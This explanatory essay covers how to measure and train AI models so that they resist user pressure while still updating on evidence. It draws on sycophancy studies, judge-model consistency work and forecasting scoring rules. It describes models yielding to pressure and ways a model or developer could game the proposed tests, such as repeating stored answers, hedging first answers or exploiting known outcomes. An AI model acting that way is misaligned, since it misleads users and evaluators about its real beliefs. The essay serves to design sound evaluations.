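Training against pressure reduced yielding on every dataset, so it would look like a success if judged only by a sycophancy test. But on EX-FEVER the model's updating rate also fell, by about 54 points for reference notes and 49 for the user's claims. Before training, the model had corrected around 80% of its errors on similar claims when shown a reference note, so after training it would correct only about a quarter. On PopQA, resistance to pressure and updating both improved, which shows that training a model to resist pressure doesn't have to make it update less.

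A likely reason for the damage is that in every example of resisting pressure, the right response is to repeat the earlier answer. A model can learn to do this without learning to tell pressure from evidence. Training aimed only at updating sometimes made models yield more to pressure. On AQuA, it raised the same model's updating rate for reference notes by 15 points and its yielding rate by 11.7.

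Joint training includes examples where the model should keep its answer and examples where it should change it, so the model can't succeed by always repeating its earlier answer. Joint training removed the damage on EX-FEVER, but yielding on AQuA rose. Across 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, Ma and colleagues found a trade-off in 7 after joint DPO and 6 after joint fine-tuning. Among the cases where training only against pressure reduced yielding, they found a trade-off in 9 of 12 with DPO and 9 of 13 with fine-tuning.

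These counts somewhat overstate the problem because they include any worsening, however small. TruthfulQA had only 120 test questions, so the 3-point fall in the first row of the table represents about two questions. Sampling error can't explain the falls on EX-FEVER, which had 1,000 test questions. Training can also fail altogether. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded to pressure before training, but DPO intended to make it resist pressure made it yield more often on all four datasets.

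A model that believed every passage would score 100% on the updating rate, because the evidence Ma and colleagues used always supported the right answer. They did not test false or conflicting evidence, and training a model for a high updating rate could make it easier to mislead with an invented source.

### Shared components inside the models

Ma and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. For both yielding and updating, they estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's preference between the right and the wrong answer. Depending on the model and dataset, between 38% and 90% of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating, while two random selections would have shared less than 0.03%.

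To check that such components mattered, the researchers copied the components' activity from a run with pressure or evidence into a run without it. On PopQA, copying the top 5,000 reproduced between 63% and 85% of the original effect, while copying random components did almost nothing. The average changes that pressure and evidence produced in the models' internal activity also pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical.

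This fits the earlier finding that prompts against sycophancy also make models less willing to follow credible sources. However, some overlap is inevitable, even in a model that separates pressure from evidence perfectly, because both tasks require a model to read a second message and replace its first answer. The overlap explains how training on one behaviour can affect the other, but it doesn't show that the two are inseparable. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B improved at both even though 68% of its top neurons overlapped.

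The researchers tried to separate updating from yielding by removing from each steering pattern the part it shared with the other. On TruthfulQA, this raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. Many of the gains amounted to one or two questions.

### Training on changes that should not matter

A narrower method trains a model to ignore specific cues. Developers take a prompt, add something irrelevant, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers, and train the model to respond as it did to the original prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried two versions of this on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. One trained the model to match its written responses to the original prompts, the other to match its internal activity on them, and both reduced sycophancy.

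By the rule for harmless penalties, this reward is safe if the cue is irrelevant, because an honest model gives the same answer to both prompts and loses nothing. But the training against pressure that Ma and colleagues studied also did not penalise an honest model, and it never rewarded ignoring evidence, yet the Llama model learned to ignore evidence anyway. A reward that gives an honest model no reason to change can still teach an imperfect one too broad a habit, so developers also need to test cases in which the added text should change the answer.

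They also have to decide which cues are irrelevant. As the earlier example of a 90% belief showed, ignoring an opinion that a user states without evidence does very little harm when the model is fairly sure, but ignoring a document would do much more.

Sometimes two answers should agree but neither is known to be right. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in judge models, which check whether an AI system's responses break a set of rules. Six judges checked 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, both one rule at a time and all at once.

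The judges were more lenient when they were given all the rules together. In one case, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57. The share of conversations with conflicting verdicts rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with the full set.

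Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on the full set agree with its separate verdicts, and report that such training can substantially reduce inconsistency. Consistency alone can't determine which standard is right because, as they point out, training in the other direction, towards the more lenient verdicts, would be an equally valid way to make the judge consistent.

The separate verdicts are not an obviously better target. If a judge checked 57 rules separately, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each, it would report at least one violation in 44% of harmless conversations. Training the judge to match those verdicts would make it consistent but far too strict. These errors could also explain part of the rise in conflicts as the number of rules grows, but not why judges became more lenient on particular rules.

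### Moral arguments that became more stable

A model can also become more consistent as a side effect of training for something else. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged which was better in every pair. Arguments that won more comparisons received a higher reward. The researchers hoped a model that argued better would also judge better.

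They then tested the model on other moral questions. The table shows how often it changed its verdict when the options appeared in reverse order, how often it accepted the user's questionable framing of a problem, how often it sided with whoever was telling the story, and how often it identified the moral of a fable.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
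| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options has no bearing on a moral question, so the first change is an improvement. But an evaluator would have been wrong to take it as a sign of better judgement. The model had become more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and hedging less, but it had also become slightly worse at the fables and more willing to reason from the user's assumptions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

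The framing figures come from the model's own grading, but grading of the same responses by a larger model also showed an increase, of 4.3 points. The study trained one small model, once in each of three versions, so these effect sizes may not hold elsewhere. All three versions became more stable under reordering, but none became less sycophantic.

The improvement didn't extend to the model's performance as a judge. After training, reversing the order of two arguments written by people changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples of good answers made its moral verdicts even more stable than training did, with only 2.1% changing when the options were reversed. With those examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

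## Scoring a sequence of answers without penalising updates

Training a model to agree with itself can make its answers steadier without making them better. An evaluator who wants good answers on every date, not only the last one, can leave consistency out of the score. They can instead score each dated answer against the outcome with a proper scoring rule and average the scores.

### Fixed weights keep every report honest

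Suppose a forecaster reports x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ on n dates, and the outcome is Y. The evaluator charges

w₁(x₁ − Y)² + w₂(x₂ − Y)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − Y)²,

with positive weights chosen in advance. Each report appears in only one term, so it can't change the penalty on any other report. The best report on each date is therefore the forecaster's belief on that date, whatever the forecaster said before.

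Suppose two forecasters start at 0.5 on a question that stays open for 100 days. Halfway through, news arrives that justifies 0.9. One forecaster moves to 0.9 and the other stays at 0.5. Both receive a penalty of 0.25 a day for the first 50 days. After that, the expected daily penalty falls to 0.09 for the forecaster who updated, as for the honest forecaster in the earlier comparison, and remains 0.25 for the other. Over the whole period, the expected daily penalty averages 0.17 for the forecaster who updated and 0.25 for the one who didn't.

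Updating late or only partway also worsens the score. Each day of delay adds 0.0016 to the updater's average score, and a forecaster who moves to 0.7 instead of 0.9 averages 0.19.

### How forecasting tournaments do it

The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, scored its volunteers this way. As Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) describe in *Small steps to accuracy*, the project calculated a Brier score for every day a question was open and carried each forecast forward until the volunteer changed it. For days before a volunteer's first forecast, it filled in the average score of the other people in the same experimental group.

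Metaculus averages over time too, but with a score based on the logarithmic rule. A constant 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. The 70% forecast counts twice because it still applied on the fourth day.

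Metaculus chose this method because it rewards people for keeping their forecasts current. Metaculus acknowledges that the method gives a poor score to someone with good judgement who forgets to update. A tester who queries a model on a schedule doesn't have this problem.

The weights must not depend on the outcome, and this is easy to get wrong when a question can end early. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves no. If the evaluator averages only over the days before the question resolves, the first two weeks make up the whole score when the event happens, but only 2/52 of it when it doesn't. A forecaster who reports x for those two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected penalty of

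0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²,

which is lowest when x is 0.74. The forecaster does best to say 74% while believing 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Metaculus avoids this problem by averaging over the planned length of the question and scoring every day after an early resolution as zero. The two weeks then count for 2/52 of the total in both cases, so the best forecast to report is again 10%.

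### Do good forecasters make small updates?

Small updates are a sign of a good forecaster, according to Atanasov and colleagues, who studied forecasts by 515 Good Judgment volunteers on 481 questions. They grouped the volunteers by how often and how far they revised their forecasts on one set of questions, then used Brier scores to measure their accuracy on another.

| Revisions | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution |
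|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Volunteers who made small revisions were more accurate than those who made large ones, mainly because their first forecasts were better and they had less to correct. The finding therefore doesn't clearly support rewarding stability. Frequent revisers started out no better than anyone else and improved over time, while volunteers who often re-entered the same forecast were less accurate.

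Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the volunteers' final forecasts as if every revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% worsened Brier scores by up to 4%, while enlarging the revisions by 20% to 30% improved scores by 0.3%. Even volunteers who made small revisions would have scored slightly better with larger ones. An evaluator might use small, frequent revisions to spot a promising forecaster before any outcomes are known, but rewarding small revisions would encourage forecasters to shrink their revisions, which makes them less accurate.

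### Paying for improvement

Another approach rewards a forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed this for groups of people who take turns to revise a shared forecast. Anyone can change it at any time. With the Brier score, someone who changes it from r to x receives

(r − Y)² − (x − Y)²

once the outcome is known, and has to pay if the result is negative. The forecaster can't change r, so the best x is an honest one.

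If a forecaster moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster loses 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. For someone who believes 0.9, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. A squared consistency penalty with a weight of 1 would subtract the same amount.

The rule works less well for one model that answers on several dates. Suppose the shared forecast starts at 0.5 and the same model changes it to 0.7, then 0.4, then 0.9, and the event happens. The payments are 0.16, −0.27 and 0.35, which add up to 0.24. Going straight from 0.5 to 0.9 would have earned the same total, because each intermediate penalty is added once and subtracted once. Only the last forecast affects the total, so the model has no reason to make the earlier ones honest. Hanson notes that with a single user the rule becomes an ordinary scoring rule.

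Rewarding later improvements more heavily makes this worse. If the second of two rewards counts double, a larger penalty on the first forecast raises the total, so the forecaster gains by opening with a terrible forecast and then correcting it. Weighting each improvement by the time left on the question fixes this by restoring the time average. In the 100-day example, an expected improvement of 0.16 with half the time left is worth 0.08, the difference between 0.25 and 0.17.

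An evaluator can also measure improvement over a forecast that the model doesn't control, such as a market price on the same date. The terms then don't cancel when the scores are added up, and the model still has an incentive to report honestly each time.

### Asking what a forecaster expects to learn

Evaluators may also want to know how much a forecaster expects to learn. Two people might each give themselves a 50% chance of passing an exam, even if one expects to know the result for certain after sitting it and the other expects to have no idea. Ordinary scores of their pre-exam forecasts can't distinguish them.

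Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, offer choices that reveal how much a person expects to learn. For example, a person who thinks a pass and a fail equally likely can take $6 now, or wait until after the exam and then choose between a bet that pays $10 for a pass and one that pays $10 for a fail. Someone who expects to learn nothing by then values waiting at $5 and takes the $6. Someone who expects to learn the result values waiting at $10 and waits.

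A long series of such offers would reveal all of the person's expectations, but it would be tedious. Chambers and Lambert instead ask the person to state, before the exam, how likely each possible later belief is. The experimenter then draws one offer at random and makes the choice that best fits the stated expectations. A false statement risks the wrong choice, so the person does strictly best by answering honestly. Chambers and Lambert prove that suitable methods exist for any number of dates, even if the experimenter never sees what the person learned. They also give a formula for evaluating a learning model, which averages over the random offers so that luck in the draw doesn't affect the score.

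Chambers and Lambert show why a tester can't simply ask forecasters to predict their own later forecasts and score the predictions against those forecasts. The forecasters will adjust their later forecasts to make the predictions look good. A consistency penalty causes the same distortion. A tester who asks a model on Monday how it would respond to a committee's approval should therefore not reward it on Friday for matching that plan.

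### Prizes for rank

Proper scores no longer guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy when forecasters care more about winning than about the score itself. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

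This problem also arises in practice. In 2017, the data-science company Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball results. The winner said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

A contest with many questions reduces the incentive to exaggerate, but *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clear leader may then prefer to be too cautious. Suppose one forecaster knows that every event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. Honest forecasts beat a constant 50% only if more than 70% of the events turn out the likelier way, while forecasts of 70% and 30% beat it if more than 60% do. With many events, both strategies are nearly certain to win, so hedging rarely changes the result,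 but a forecaster who wants only to win still has a reason to misreport every probability by 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly best for everyone. They propose a lottery in which a better proper score gives a better chance of winning. An AI evaluator who has no prize to award can publish the scores with their margins of error and put little emphasis on first place.

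### Choosing when and what to answer

A forecaster can improve their average score by avoiding difficult questions. According to Sempere and Lawsen, someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, an honest 70% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, which would make the average worse.

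Waiting can improve a score in the same way. If the evaluator in the 100-day example counted only the days with a forecast, someone who stayed silent until the news arrived would average 0.09, much better than the 0.17 for the person who answered from the start. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a partial remedy. The site reports the median user's score over the days when a forecaster had an active forecast, so comparing the two scores accounts for a late start.

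People who answer only a few questions can also top a ranking by average score through luck. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their average score relative to others, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions. It now gives users with fewer than 40 questions a score of zero for each missing one. Testers of AI models can be stricter and require an answer to every question on every date, counting any refusal as a forecast of 50%.

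### When changing plans is expensive

The best argument for stability is that users lose money or trust when forecasts change. Those losses are real, but it is usually better for the user to account for them than for the forecaster to build them into the forecast.

Suppose a company has not prepared for the law that the bill would create. If the bill passes and the company is unprepared, it loses $50,000. If the company prepares and the bill fails, it wastes $50,000. Changing plans costs $10,000 either way. If the forecast probability that the bill passes is p, the expected cost in thousands of dollars is 50p for keeping the current plan and 10 + 50(1 − p) for switching.

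| Forecast that the bill passes | Keep the plan | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.70 | 35 | 25 |

The company should prepare when the forecast exceeds 0.6 and switch back only if the forecast later drops below 0.4. A forecast that fluctuates between 0.45 and 0.55 therefore never changes the plan, even without smoothing.

Now suppose that the forecaster, trying to be helpful, moves only halfway from 0.4 to 0.7 and reports 0.55. The planner keeps the old plan, believing it will cost 27.5 on average, when the true average is 35. Switching would have cost 25. The cost of switching has influenced the decision twice, through the forecast and through the planner's own rule.

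Users also need different thresholds for acting on a forecast. A company that pays 30 to change plans should wait for a forecast above 0.8, while a journalist who can rewrite a sentence for free should respond at 0.5. No single smoothed forecast suits them both, but an honest forecast does because each user can apply their own threshold to it.

The planner may have a further reason to wait. If the company could switch after the final vote and still be ready in time, waiting would cost only 7 on average, because the company would pay the 10 only if the bill passed. To decide whether to wait, the planner needs to know when news is likely to arrive, as well as today's probability. Chambers and Lambert point out that a probability alone is enough only for decisions that don't unfold over time.

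Keeping users' trust similarly calls for separating forecasts from decisions about when to send alerts. In the snow-forecast experiments, wrong forecasts reduced trust more than changed ones did. A company worried about irritating its users can send alerts only when a forecast crosses a threshold that matters to them, and explain what changed. The latest honest forecast should still be available to anyone who asks. An AI agent can likewise keep its plan while reporting that its forecast has changed.

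### A test with three results

An evaluator can combine these ideas in a test of, say, 200 yes/no questions about future events and report three separate results.

To measure how much answers vary when the information stays the same, the tester asks each question ten times in separate conversations, using several wordings with the same meaning. The result is the typical standard deviation of the answers to a question.

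To measure how the model responds to pressure and evidence, the tester sends one of two messages after its first answer, using a fresh copy of the conversation for each. Both messages argue for the same answer in the same tone and at the same length, but one contains relevant new facts and the other only applies pressure. Pressure should push towards right and wrong answers equally often, so that it carries no information. Some of the evidence should also point towards answers that turn out to be wrong, because otherwise a model that believes everything would do well. The tester reports how far the model moved on average after each kind of message, and how far the evidence justified moving. A panel of forecasters can estimate the justified movement, or the tester can use constructed problems for which Bayes' rule gives it exactly.

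For the dated forecasts, the tester fixes the dates and weights in advance, gives the model the latest news on each date and calculates the average Brier score. The tester also publishes the scores of a constant forecast and of a market or crowd on the same dates.

Suppose the honest forecast for each question starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1 halfway through. The table shows how three invented models might do.

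| Result | Stubborn model | Compliant model | Good updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on identical information | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Movement after pressure | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Movement after evidence (0.40 justified) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average Brier score on dated forecasts | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The stubborn model has the best spread and resists pressure perfectly, but it ignores evidence and scores no better than a constant 50%. The compliant model's forecasts are as accurate as the good updater's because nobody argues with it during that part of the test, so the two differ only in how they respond to the pressure messages. The dated scores are still necessary because a model can move by the right amount from a badly wrong starting point.

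Developers could still game each part. A model can reduce its spread by storing its first answer to a question and repeating it, or by rounding every forecast to the nearest 10%. Testers can make this harder by including pairs of similar questions that should get different answers, such as whether a bill will pass by June or by December.

In the message test, a model might learn to treat any message containing a citation or a number as evidence. The tester should therefore put irrelevant citations in some of the pressure messages and write some of the evidence in casual language. A model could also give a first answer closer to 50% than its actual belief, which leaves more room to move when evidence arrives. Scoring the first answers as well would penalise this.

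A model can score well on the dated forecasts by copying other forecasts or by already knowing the outcome. Metaculus hides its crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions because copying it earns a decent score. A tester can instead show every model the crowd forecast and report how much each one improves on it. Prior knowledge of the outcome is harder to rule out in tests on past events. Yuan and colleagues told their models what date to assume and to use only information available by then, but a model that already knows the outcome may not be able to ignore it. Asking about events that haven't happened yet is safer, although the results take longer. Even then, a developer could enter several versions of a model that exaggerate in different directions and advertise whichever one scored well by luck, so the tester should publish the results of every version entered.
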